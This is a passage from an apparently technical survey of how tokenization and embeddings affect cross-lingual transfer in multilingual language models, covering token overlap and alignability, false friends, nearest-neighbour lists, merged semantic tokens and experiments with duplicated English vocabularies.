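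*One Form to Transfer Them All* (Zhang, Jencks and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by its frequency when measuring overlap, and corrects for rare tokens, punctuation, text that switches between languages and samples of unequal size. Tracing single tokens requires the same precautions.

### Matching tokens across parallel text

Counting identical strings also misses many similarities between languages written in different scripts. Hindi and Urdu are so similar in speech that many people consider them one language, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu the Arabic one. The word for "book" sounds the same in both, but the two spellings have no characters in common, so none of their tokens match. Hindi and Urdu therefore score about as low on literal overlap as two unrelated languages.

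Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, propose a different measure, token alignability, which measures how well the tokens of two languages correspond in translated sentences, regardless of how the tokens are spelled. They split up to 300,000 sentence pairs into subword tokens and trained eflomal, a statistical word aligner, to learn which tokens tend to occur in each other's translations. They then ran the aligner on a smaller set of translated sentences and recorded the proportion of tokens it linked to exactly one partner, along with the eflomal score, which is the aligner's estimate of how probable its links are.

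If the Hindi token for "book" almost always appears opposite the same Urdu token, the score will be good, even though the literal overlap is zero.

To see whether alignability is useful, Hämmerl and colleagues compared how well it and literal overlap predict transfer, in which a model learns a task from examples in one language and then performs it in another. They took the models and their test results from earlier work. They measured literal overlap with the Jensen–Shannon measure from the comparison of speech codes, applied to token frequencies. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation for a model with a byte-pair tokenizer. A value of 1 means that the score ranks all language pairs in the same order as the test results, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

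| Task | Overlap, same script | Alignability, same script | Overlap, different scripts | Alignability, different scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (understanding) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Parts of speech | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Names | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Between languages with different scripts, alignability predicts better than literal overlap on the three tasks that label single words, and literal overlap is almost useless for part-of-speech tagging. When the languages share a script, literal overlap predicts better on three of the four tasks. The simpler measure, the proportion of tokens with one partner, does worse than the eflomal score on most tasks.

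On XNLI, the amount of training text in the target language predicted transfer from English better than either measure, with a correlation of 0.80 for the same model. Results were also mixed for three larger models that generate text, Mistral, Aya 23 and Llama 3. Hämmerl and colleagues didn't test transfer with these models and measured only how similar the hidden states of translated sentences were. Alignability predicted this similarity better than overlap did for Mistral, but worse for Aya 23 and Llama 3.

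Alignability describes a whole pair of languages, not a single token. Like the code-translation test, it also can't detect swapped meanings, because the aligner would learn the swap. Part of the score also reflects how similar the two languages' grammars are, rather than the tokenizer.

A correlation also doesn't show that changing the tokenizer would improve transfer. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) describes an experiment on a related question, using 39 one-billion-parameter models trained on either one language or English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 tokens, but one was built from 419 languages and the others from 20, five or two. Tokenizers that covered fewer languages had more tokens for each language.

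With more tokens for each language, translated sentences had similar hidden states at an earlier layer. For English and German, at least 90% of sentences were closest to their own translation from layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer, and from layer 13 with the 419-language one. Transfer hardly changed, though. Von Rad and colleagues measured it by how much adding English to the training text improved the model's predictions in the other language, and all four tokenizers were within half a percentage point of their average. This differs from learning a task in one language and doing it in another, so the result doesn't contradict the correlations in the table. But it is a reason not to treat more similar hidden states as proof of better transfer.

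Zhang and colleagues converted all text to Latin letters before training, so that Hindi and Urdu both have *kitaab* for "book". Their smallest model's average score on a language-understanding test in eight languages rose from 69.4 to 72.6. However, the gains didn't follow the amount of overlap. When they used a phonetic alphabet instead, English and Spanish had fewer tokens in common, yet transfer between them held up. Converting to Latin letters also reduced the same training text from 50 billion tokens to 33 billion and left more of the vocabulary for whole words, so token sharing was only one of several changes.

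### Sharing similar or dissimilar tokens

Isolating the effect of sharing requires keeping the text and its tokenization the same and changing only which tokens have the same number in both languages. Kallini and colleagues did this for English paired with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. They tokenized all the text once, with the tokenizer of the multilingual model XLM-R, and then renumbered some of the tokens in the second language. Suppose "actor" is token 5,000. If the token is shared, Spanish keeps that number. Otherwise, they add the vocabulary size, about 250,000, so the Spanish "actor" becomes token 255,000 and gets its own embedding.

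They trained 24 models, one for each language pair in each of four settings. The first setting shares all tokens that occur in both languages. The second shares only tokens with similar meanings, such as "actor", and the third shares only those with dissimilar meanings, such as "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. The fourth shares no tokens, not even punctuation.

To decide which tokens had similar meanings in the two languages, they averaged each token's hidden states from layer 5 of XLM-R over 100 occurrences in each language. They chose this layer because it best separated cognates from other words in English and Dutch. They then ranked the tokens by the cosine similarity between the two averages and put the top half in the similar group and the bottom half in the dissimilar one.

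Each model had 85 million parameters besides its embeddings and read 6.6 billion tokens. Afterwards it learned XNLI from English examples and took the test in the other language. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 33%:

| Second language | All shared | Similar only | Dissimilar only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
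| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

The models with no shared tokens did little better than guessing in most languages, although their English scores were about the same as the other models'. Sharing only the dissimilar tokens still improved the score by at least 9 points in every language. For Spanish and German, sharing the similar tokens helped almost exactly as much as sharing the dissimilar ones. For the other four languages, sharing the similar tokens helped more, and the gap was largest for Arabic.

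Results were similar on a second test, in which the model answers questions about a text. With Arabic, the models scored 29.6 out of 100 when all tokens were shared, 29.0 when only the similar ones were, 9.5 when only the dissimilar ones were, and 6.1 when none were.

Frequency makes the advantage of the similar tokens more impressive. Both groups have the same number of tokens, but in Spanish the dissimilar ones account for 67% of the text and the similar ones for only 19%. In Arabic text the groups are about equally frequent, at 8% and 10%, which makes Arabic the fairest of the six comparisons on this point. It is also where meaning mattered most. (The similar tokens in Arabic and Chinese text are often English words, so what helps may be the English inside the Arabic text, more than any likeness between Arabic and English vocabulary.)

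*False Friends Are Not Foes*, by Kallini and colleagues, shows that a vocabulary with many mismatched tokens can support transfer, but its dissimilar group includes more than false friends. The group covers two-thirds of all Spanish text, so it must include many of the most common tokens, and a token just below the middle of the ranking may mean nearly the same in both languages. The group probably also contains many fragments like "can", which have no meaning of their own that could differ between the languages.

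The experiment also doesn't show that false friends are harmless. Measuring their effect would require comparing a model that shares everything with one that shares everything except the false friends. The closest comparison in the table is between the first two columns, where separating the dissimilar tokens raised the score for Turkish by almost 7 points and lowered it for Chinese by about 3. Some of this may be chance, since there was only one model for each setting.

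### Friends and false friends in Dutch and English

A smaller experiment used actual false friends. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) compiled 511 false friends in Dutch and English, such as *brand*, and 2,806 "friends", which are cognates and loanwords such as *winter*. Each word was a single token, so word fragments couldn't affect the result.

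They trained four models, each for two passes over 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. One model used a single embedding for every word form that occurs in both languages. Another shared embeddings only for friends, and a third only for false friends. The fourth used separate embeddings for each language's words. All four shared punctuation and names, so even the fourth model shared some tokens between the languages, unlike the models with no overlap in the previous experiment.

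The test measured surprisal, which is low when a model considers a word likely:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives the word based on the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with 1/16 has a surprisal of 4. Škrjanec and colleagues compared each false friend with a control word that exists only in Dutch, using the same sentence for both. For example, *De beelden van de … zullen hen* ("the images of the … will … them") contained either *brand* (fire) or *kogel* (bullet). They used 32 such sentences for false friends. For friends, they used 22 English sentences, with pairs such as "winter" and "prison".

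A shared embedding made both friends and false friends easier to predict than their controls, although one might expect it to cause confusion with false friends. When the two languages had separate embeddings for a word, neither kind was reliably easier or harder to predict than its controls.

The likely reason is frequency. A shared embedding for *brand* is trained on Dutch sentences about fires and English ones about companies, so it gets more training than the embedding of a word found only in Dutch. When Škrjanec and colleagues accounted for each word's frequency in English, the advantage of false friends over their controls fell by half and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because with 32 sentences a real effect of that size could easily miss significance. Frequency is also hard to separate from word type, because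 the control words never occur in English.

Dutch people read friends faster than control words in the same kind of sentences in English, but in Dutch sentences their reading times for false friends and controls didn't differ significantly. Only the model that shared friends and separated false friends produced both results. Škrjanec and colleagues had to specify which words were friends and which were false friends, so the model doesn't explain how people distinguish them.

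Both experiments suggest that sharing a token between false friends doesn't necessarily hurt the model's predictions and can even improve them. But surprisal measures how strongly the model expects the word *brand*, not how it interprets the word afterwards. A model could become better at predicting *brand* in Dutch, where it means "fire", and still interpret it as "trademark". Comparing the model's predictions for the words that follow would be a better test of meaning. After *brand* in a Dutch sentence, a model that understood the word should expect words about smoke and firefighters.

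### How context separates the meanings

A false friend with a single embedding can still get different hidden states in the two languages, just as "bank" does in sentences about money and about rivers. Suppose the embedding of "brand" is (2, 2), and that Dutch words before it add (0, 3) while English words add (3, 0). The hidden states are then (2, 5) and (5, 2). Their cosine similarity is still 0.69, but later layers can easily tell them apart and treat one as a fire and the other as a trademark. (Real hidden states have hundreds of numbers, which leaves much more room for such differences.)

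Kallini and colleagues found evidence that this happens. In their models with all tokens shared, any difference between a token's English and foreign uses had to come from context. They compared layer 6 hidden states for the 500 tokens with the most similar meanings across languages and the 500 with the least similar. In all six language pairs, the hidden states were clearly less similar for the tokens with the least similar meanings. The average gap was 1.3 to 2.5 times the typical spread within a group, which is very large by the usual standards.

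Škrjanec and colleagues found less separation. The words before a friend or false friend had quite different hidden states in Dutch and English, so the models had enough information to recognise the language. But when the word itself had a shared embedding, its hidden states were similar across the two languages, whether or not its meanings matched. These models were trained on fewer than a billion tokens, compared with 6.6 billion for those of Kallini and colleagues, and may not have learned to use context as well. The studies also tested different words. Kallini and colleagues chose theirs from the extremes of a similarity ranking, which makes a large gap more likely.

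Without context, a model has only a word's spelling to go by. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five language models from before 2025 on words such as "gift", which means "poison" in German. When the models were given the words in isolation, they often did worse than guessing on false friends, though some did well on cognates. A model that didn't know the words should score about as well as guessing, so a lower score suggests that the models treated similar spelling as a sign of similar meaning.

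This bias can't come only from shared tokens. Tanwar and colleagues also count differently spelled pairs, such as English "blank" and Spanish *blanco*, as false friends, and a tokenizer may well give these words different tokens.

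## Token embeddings: neighbours in other languages and merged synonyms

Translations usually have separate tokens for the same meaning, unlike a false friend such as *brand*, which is one token with two meanings. "Bread", Spanish *pan* and Russian *хлеб*, for example, are three tokens, each with its own embedding. Ordinary training includes no list of translations, so the model has to learn from text alone that these tokens share a meaning. If they occur in similar contexts, training may move their embeddings close to each other. One can check for this in the embedding table without running the model.

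### How neighbour lists work and mislead

The usual tool is a nearest-neighbour list. For a chosen token, a program computes the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of every other token,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and lists the tokens with the highest values. The bars stand for the length of a vector, so only its direction counts. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and so do (6, 8) and (4, 3). A list of 50 neighbours always has 50 entries, even if none of them is close.

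Even perfect synonyms can have different embeddings. Real synonyms differ slightly in use, so Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, made perfect ones by giving each of a small model's 16,000 tokens a twin with a different ID and choosing between the twins at random every time the token occurred. After training on 1.2 billion tokens, the twins' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, with higher values for frequent tokens and lower values for rare ones. A rare word and its translation could therefore have a modest cosine similarity just because neither has had much training. The twins also occurred in the same sentences, which translations rarely do. When Gaber and colleagues kept their two copies of English apart, the embeddings of matching tokens did not end up close.

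Word frequency can also distort the order of a list of neighbours. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) warned that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings warrant. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity between BERT's hidden states underestimates how similar people judge frequent words to be.

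Another distortion comes from hubs, which are vectors that are close to a great many others and so turn up in list after list. Hubs aren't always errors. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that when a model compares its hidden state with the possible next tokens, the hubs are frequent tokens that are often reasonable guesses. In a search for translations, though, a hub is just noise. A common correction, which Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, use, lowers the score of vectors that are close to everything:

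score(a, b) = 2 cos(a, b) − r(a) − r(b)

Here r(a) is the average cosine between a and its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, and r(b) is the same average for b. Suppose "bread" has a cosine of 0.60 with a Spanish hub and 0.55 with *pan*, so the hub ranks first by cosine. If r is 0.50 for "bread", 0.65 for the hub and 0.45 for *pan*, the hub scores 0.05 and *pan* scores 0.15, so *pan* ranks first by score.

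Script can hide a shared meaning in a similar way. In a toy embedding of three numbers, the first encodes the script and the other two encode the meaning. "Bread" is (1, 5, 0), its Russian translation *хлеб* is (−1, 5, 0) and "milk" is (1, 0, 5). The cosine of "bread" is 0.92 with *хлеб* and 0.04 with "milk". If the first number is 10 or −10 instead of 1 or −1, the cosine with *хлеб* drops to −0.6 and the cosine with "milk" rises to 0.8. The translation then disappears from the list of nearest neighbours, although the two numbers that encode the meaning haven't changed.

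Some tokens have no meaning that a neighbour could share. For instance, a single Amharic character can be split into several tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tried to replace such groups of tokens with one vector in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. For Amharic, some methods that worked well in other languages did badly when they used the embeddings but better when they used vectors from later layers. The pieces probably acquire most of their meaning inside the layers, so a list of neighbours from the embedding table can't show it.

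### Neighbours in XLM-R and mT5

The best-known study of this kind, *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023), compares two multilingual models, XLM-R-XL (3.5 billion parameters) and mT5-XL (3.7 billion), each with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. It sorted the tokens by script rather than by language, because a string such as "war" is both an English noun and a German verb. Numbers, punctuation and symbols had their own categories. A token with several kinds of characters went into the category that most of its characters belonged to.

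They took a random 1% of the tokens and counted the categories among each token's 50 nearest neighbours. The average was 7.61 for mT5 and 1.64 for XLM-R. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise a token's category from its embedding. It was right for 99.24% of XLM-R's tokens and 93.32% of mT5's, compared with 50% for guessing. So both tables encode the script, but in mT5 it has less influence on which tokens are close, as in the first version of the bread example.

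A count of scripts is a poor measure of shared meaning. Fifty tokens picked at random from the vocabulary would also come from many scripts, quite possibly more than 7.61. On the other hand, a list of translations in French, German, Turkish and Vietnamese would count as a single category, because all four languages use the Latin alphabet. What makes the mT5 result interesting is the neighbours themselves, which Wen-Yi and Mimno describe as often being translations. They don't give a rate, but they print the closest neighbours for a few tokens with English glosses. These are the numbers of printed neighbours that translate the token into another language, going by the glosses. "USA" counts as a translation of アメリカ, but related forms such as "Comments", "Commentary" and "American" don't count:

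| Token | XLM-R | mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comment (English) | 0 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| *när* (Swedish, "when") | 2 of 18 | 6 of 15 |
| アメリカ (Japanese, "America") | 5 of 20 | 9 of 17 |

The difference is clear, but three tokens chosen as illustrations can't give a rate for the whole vocabulary. About 40% of mT5's tokens occur in the multilingual dictionaries that Wen-Yi and Mimno consulted, so a rate for those would be easy to compute. XLM-R's neighbours for "Comment" are other English words found on web pages, such as "Review", "Blog" and "Share". Its neighbours for アメリカ do include the Korean, Chinese and Persian words for America, so it places some translations close together. The strong influence of script may obscure many more. One way to check would be to subtract each script's average embedding before comparing tokens.

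mT5's lists contain plenty of tokens that aren't translations. The neighbours of "Nike" include the brand's name in Japanese, Arabic and Korean, but also Adidas, Reebok and Puma. Those of アメリカ include the Japanese words for England and France. Such words occur in the same kinds of sentences, which is all that training on text can detect.

The list for *när* has a stranger group of errors: English "near", *nær* ("closer") and *lähe*, which Wen-Yi and Mimno gloss as Estonian for "go". But Finnish *lähellä* means "near", and so does Swedish *nära*. If the tokenizer cuts some forms of *nära* after the first three letters, the token *när* means "when" in some sentences and is part of a word for "near" in others, and its single embedding has to represent both. Tracing the token to its source words would show whether this happens.

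Wen-Yi and Mimno ran two checks that affect how far the neighbour lists can be trusted. In mT5, they found no relation between a token's frequency and the number of scripts among its neighbours, so the mixing isn't confined to rare tokens that were barely trained. They also found that two sizes of XLM-R shared up to 60 of a token's 100 nearest neighbours, but different sizes of mT5 shared only 20 to 30. That is far more than chance, but most of an mT5 token's neighbours would change with a different model size.

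They could not explain why the two families differ. The models have different architectures, training methods and training text, and separating their effects would require training new models. One possible explanation is that XLM-R uses the same table to read tokens and to predict hidden ones, while mT5 has a separate table for each. To predict "bread" rather than *pan* in an English sentence, XLM-R has to keep their vectors apart, but mT5 does not need to do this in its input table. This explanation fits the result, but other differences between the models might too.

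### Ranking a translation among similar words

A neighbour list is more informative if every candidate had a fair chance of appearing in it. Rooryck and colleagues nearly met this condition in a study of small models, with about 98 million parameters, trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. They tested whether training on sentences that mix languages, such as "Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas", brings translations closer together.

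For each word, they ranked its true translation among other words of that language, matched for part of speech and frequency, using the score that corrects for hubs. Suppose the word is "bread" and the candidates are Dutch nouns that are about as common as *brood*. If *brood* still comes out near the top, the reason can't be that it is a noun or that it is common. (As they describe the procedure, the frequency matching pairs each word that they had inserted into foreign text with one that they hadn't. Candidates for the same word may therefore still differ somewhat in frequency.)

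Training on mixed text raised the median rank of the translation by 6.4 percentile points for the inserted words and by 4.5 points for words that never appeared in foreign text. The effect therefore spread beyond the words the model had seen mixed. English and Dutch words were already close without mixed text, and most of the improvement was between languages with different scripts.

However, this test represents each word by its hidden states, averaged over several sentences and over layers 6 to 11 of 12, rather than by its vector in the embedding table. The models trained with and without mixed text had very similar embedding tables, while their early layers differed much more. Part of that similarity probably comes from giving both models the same random starting values, since embeddings from unrelated starting values can't be compared this way. Still, a neighbour list made from the embedding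 table might have missed the improvement.

The same study illustrates why the correct translation's rank is a better measure than how often it comes first. In a test with 997 whole sentences, the models trained without mixed text gave the correct Chinese translation of an English sentence a median rank of 105, compared with 499 for a random order. The models had a rough correspondence between the languages, but it was too weak to put the correct translation first more than about 5.5% of the time, which would look like failure if only first places were counted.

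### Giving similar tokens one embedding

A low rank or a high cosine describes the table, but the model may not depend on it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Tomato, Tomahto, Tomate*, used a more demanding test. They forced similar tokens to share one embedding and measured how much worse the model became. Their main model was mBERT, an older multilingual model with a vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens. The procedure has five steps:

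1. Choose how many embeddings to keep, from 5% to 40% of the original number.
2. Sort the tokens into that many groups with K-means. This program starts with a set of centres, assigns each token to the centre with the highest cosine, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats.
3. Give every token in a group the average of the group's embeddings. The group is now what Zhang and colleagues call a semantic token.
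4. Train the whole model a little longer on Wikipedia text in 28 languages, so that the layers can adapt.
5. Train and test it on the tasks.

The text is still cut into the same subword tokens as before, but the model can no longer distinguish the members of a group. There were five tasks: marking names in ten African languages, finding the answer to a question in a passage, XNLI, sorting passages by how well they answer a query, and retrieving such passages from a large collection. The table gives each score as a percentage of what the model achieved with its full vocabulary and the same extra training:

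| Embeddings kept | Names | Answers | XNLI | Sorting | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 48,000 (40%) | 97.6% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 89.7% |
| about 24,000 (20%) | 95.4% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 83.2% |
| about 12,000 (10%) | 94.8% | 95.7% | 91.9% | 92.2% | 73.6% |
| about 6,000 (5%) | 93.2% | 93.2% | 88.1% | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| about 6,000, dictionary step first | 92.8% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 67.0% |

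In the last row, Zhang and colleagues used bilingual dictionaries to move the embeddings of translations closer together before making the groups. Their main result, that 5% of the vocabulary is enough for 90% of the performance on the first four tasks, depends on this step.

On XNLI, the percentage of the original score retained overstates how well the model did, because guessing gets a third of the answers right. With 6,000 embeddings and no dictionary, the score fell from 75.1% to 66.2%, which is 88% of the original score but only 79% of its margin over guessing. The loss is still surprisingly small, given that the average group had 20 tokens.

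For comparison, Zhang and colleagues shrank the vocabulary by keeping only the tokens that the tokenizer had created first. With 40% of the tokens, this worked about as well as grouping, but with fewer, scores collapsed on every task. As the groups grew, three other models lost performance at a similar rate. One was XLM-R Base, a smaller relative of XLM-R-XL, whose tokens have few neighbours in other scripts. But Zhang and colleagues had applied the dictionary step to XLM-R Base first, so its result doesn't show that XLM-R groups translations by itself.

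### What the groups contain

The printed groups, from mBERT after the dictionary step, mix good translations with looser associations. The group for "mother" contains German *Mutter*, Spanish *madre*, Indonesian *ibu* and Russian *мать*, but also "nurse". The group for "fire" contains *Feuer*, *fuego* and Vietnamese *lửa*, along with "smoke", "dust" and "tobacco". The group for "they" also contains "them" and "their", so it mixes grammatical forms.

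In some groups, the merged tokens clearly mean different things. "Heavy" shares an embedding with "hard" and "serious", but also with *leve*, which means "light" or "slight" in Spanish and Portuguese. Opposites often occur in the same contexts, so their embeddings can be close. The group for "at" contains both "to" and German *aus* ("out of"). Almost all the numbers from 63 to 99 are in one group. The group that should contain words for "I" consists mainly of single letters such as "A", "B" and "C". This is because the token "I" is also a letter, and an embedding table has no context to separate the two uses.

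A semantic token is a set of tokens that the model already represents similarly, not necessarily a set with one meaning. The difference showed in a preliminary experiment, where Zhang and colleagues grouped tokens by their dictionary translations instead of by cosine similarity and tested retrieval in Chinese without extra training. The score fell from 0.452 with the full vocabulary to 0.193, although 86% of the embeddings remained. K-means groups scored 0.304 with only 40% remaining.

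Merging translations did more harm than we would expect if the model treated them as interchangeable. Part of the reason may be that mBERT tokenizes Chinese one character at a time. A character that means "heavy" on its own can also be part of unrelated words, so averaging its embedding with that of the English "heavy" affects those words too.

### What a preserved score leaves open

Merging is a stronger test than a neighbour list because it changes the model and covers the whole vocabulary, not just the tokens someone chose to print. If the model had relied on the difference between "heavy" and "hard" for XNLI, merging them would have lowered its score.

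But the layers can often recover a lost distinction from the surrounding words, as they can with the two meanings of a false friend. They can learn to do this during the extra training, but even without it, the model with 6,000 embeddings kept 86.6% of its XNLI score.

The task may also not require the distinction. In the question-answering test, the model only has to mark where the answer is in the passage. If the question is how old someone was, it can find the number without distinguishing 63 from 99. Retrieval suffered most, and it requires the model to tell apart many passages on similar subjects. A task that asked which of two people was older would probably suffer too.

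Repeating the experiment with random groups of the same sizes would test how much the groups' meanings matter. It would show how much of its score the model can keep from context and a rough indication of each word. Only the semantic groups' advantage over the random ones would be evidence of shared meaning.

### Merging in models that write text

Zhang and colleagues tested only models that classify or compare text. A model that writes text also has to choose the next token, and it can't choose between "bread" and *pan* if its output identifies only the group they both belong to.

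Schäfer and colleagues found that merging tokens can hurt a model that predicts the next token, even when the model doesn't have to choose between the merged tokens. They merged tokens that differ only in a capital letter, a space or a plural ending, such as "now" and "Now", which are much closer in meaning than "heavy" and "hard". The merged model had to predict only the group, so they compared its probability for the group with the sum of the ordinary model's probabilities for the group's members. The merged model was still considerably worse, evidently because a capital letter or a plural ending helps the model predict what comes next.

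Some newer systems share embeddings between translations but keep a way to tell them apart. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) gives translated words the same token number in every language, which covers 61% of all tokens. It adds a separate token to identify the language of the text. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate token for each translation but shares most of the embedding. It adds whole words from ten languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Spanish, to OLMo 3 7B, a text-generating model. The first 87.5% of each new word's embedding is always identical to that of its English translation, and the remaining 12.5% can change freely.

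The tied version did better than one in which new tokens had their own embeddings. It answered 45.0% of questions about a text exactly right, compared with 38.4%, and scored 41.0% on another reading test, compared with 40.2%. This suggests that a generative model can use nearly the same vector for a word and its translation, as long as a small part of the vector can differ.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from shared meaning. A tied token needs only an eighth of the usual new parameters, so Soegeng and colleagues could add many more words for the same total. Their tokenizer used an average of 1.7 tokens for each English token, compared with 2.4 for the other version, and shorter sequences may help by themselves. They also left out the hardest cases by dropping translations of common grammatical words such as "the", excluding spellings that occur in more than one of the new languages,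 and linking each remaining word only to its most frequent English translation.

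## Identical languages with separate tokens, and different languages with shared ones

Merging the embeddings of a trained model tests which distinctions the model can do without, but not what it would have learned if translations had shared a token from the start. To find out, Gaber and colleagues trained models from scratch and measured whether a fact that a model reads in one language helps it answer questions in another. They trained some models on two identical languages with separate tokens, and others on two different languages with shared tokens.

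### Facts that exist only in the training text

It is normally hard to tell whether a model has transferred knowledge from one language to another, because a model that can name the capital of France in Arabic may have read the answer in Arabic. Gaber and colleagues avoided this problem by adding 2,048 invented facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", to the training text a controlled number of times.

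A language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts about each fact in each language, in the style of advertisements, news items or forum replies. For Arabic and Russian, it also respelled the invented names in Arabic or Cyrillic script, so even the names shared no tokens with the English versions.

The facts were in 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in the first language and in the second. Each fact in one group, for example, appeared about 20 times in English and 1,000 times in Arabic. After training, the model answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language. The answer choices for one question about Arqous are the stalks of celery, carrots, parsley and spinach. In models trained only on English, accuracy rose from 34% for facts they had never read to 96% for facts they had read most often.

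Most of the models had 360 million parameters and were trained on 7.2 billion tokens, half in each language. A few had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 140 billion tokens.

### What an exposure in another language is worth

To compare the two kinds of exposure, Gaber and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the accuracy on all the facts:

accuracy = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

N_A is the number of exposures in the language of the questions, and N_B is the number in the other language. The fit chooses the other three values. β_A is the accuracy gained per exposure in the language of the questions, and β_B is the accuracy gained per exposure in the other one. The score is their ratio:

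CL_eq = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the language of the questions, and 0% means it doesn't help at all. Because the score is a ratio, a model doesn't score higher just by learning all facts faster.

For example, one model was trained on English and on Arabic rewritten in English tokens. On English questions, β_A was 0.000444 and β_B was 0.0000796. By this formula, 1,000 English exposures add 44.4 percentage points to accuracy, and 1,000 Arabic exposures add 7.96. The score was 7.96/44.4, or 17.9%. With ordinary Arabic, the gains were 49.0 and 0.3 points, so the score was 0.6%.

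The score can differ in the other direction, from English to Arabic questions. In the first model it was 7.3%, so the average of the two directions was 12.6%. Gaber and colleagues report this average as the model's overall score.

### Two copies of English

The first experiments used two copies of English that differ only in their token numbers. If "bread" is token 5,000 in the first copy, it is token 70,536 in the second, because the vocabulary has 65,536 entries. The model only needs to learn which numbers correspond. These are the scores, for 360 million parameters unless the table gives another size:

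| Tokens in the two copies | CL_eq |
|---|---|
| Separate | −2.6% |
| Separate, 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |
| Separate, both copies trained on the same text | −0.1% |
| 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% |
| 90% of each embedding tied | 95.8% |
| Most frequent 2% of tokens fully shared | 59.9% |
| Separate, with identical starting embeddings | 78.6% |
| Separate, with words from both copies mixed in 60% of documents | 71.8% |

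The negative scores are noise around zero. With separate tokens, training the models on a fact in one copy of the language taught them practically nothing about it in the other, even at 7 billion parameters.

Each embedding has 960 numbers, so with 20% tied, 192 are always the same in both copies and the other 768 can differ. The score rises abruptly somewhere between 20% and 50% tied, but no models in that range were tested.

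Completely sharing a few common tokens also works surprisingly well. The most frequent 2% of tokens make up half of all text, and sharing them gave a score of 59.9%. How much text the shared tokens cover seems to matter more than how many there are. Two models each shared 8% of the vocabulary, but the shared tokens covered 69% of the text in one model and 47% in the other. The model with more coverage scored 66.9%, and the other scored 51.7%.

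Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, used up to eight such copies of English to measure a different effect, the extra training a model needs to predict text equally well. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps with eight copies as with one.

They also added translations to the training text, in which the same passage appeared first in one copy of the language and then in another. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly. With two copies, this didn't make them better at predicting ordinary text, even at about a billion parameters. With eight copies it did, though at the larger size only when translations made up at least half of the training text. A model can therefore learn which tokens correspond and still learn much of the language separately for each copy.

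### Similar arrangements without matching words

As mentioned earlier, the embeddings of the separate English copies had similar arrangements, but those of matching words weren't close to each other. A small example with two numbers per embedding shows how this is possible:

| Word | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| bread | (5, 1) | (−1, 5) |
| loaf | (5, 2) | (−2, 5) |
| milk | (1, 5) | (−5, 1) |

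The second copy is the first one rotated by 90 degrees. Each pair of words has the same similarity in both copies, so "bread" is close to "loaf" and far from "milk" in each. But the two embeddings of "bread" have a cosine similarity of 0. The nearest neighbour of the first copy's "milk" in the second copy is "bread", with a similarity of 0.92.

Gaber and colleagues checked for this in four of their models, three with 360 million parameters and one with 7 billion. The largest has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, and they used the one for predicting. They measured the similarity of matching tokens directly and then again after fitting a linear map, a generalised version of the rotation in the example, on 80% of the tokens and applying it to the rest. They also compared the overall arrangement of the two copies, and how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours within its own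 copy were the same in both. For each measure, 0 is the value for randomly paired tokens, and 1 means that the copies are identical:

| Model | CL_eq | Matching tokens | Matching tokens after the map | Overall arrangement | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | −2.6% | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Separate tokens, 7 billion parameters | −1.5% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Mixed words | 71.8% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
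| Identical start | 78.6% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Both models with separate tokens fit the pattern in the example. In the smaller one, the arrangements of the two copies were no more alike than those of two separately trained models. So their similarity can come entirely from both copies being English, without any connection inside the model.

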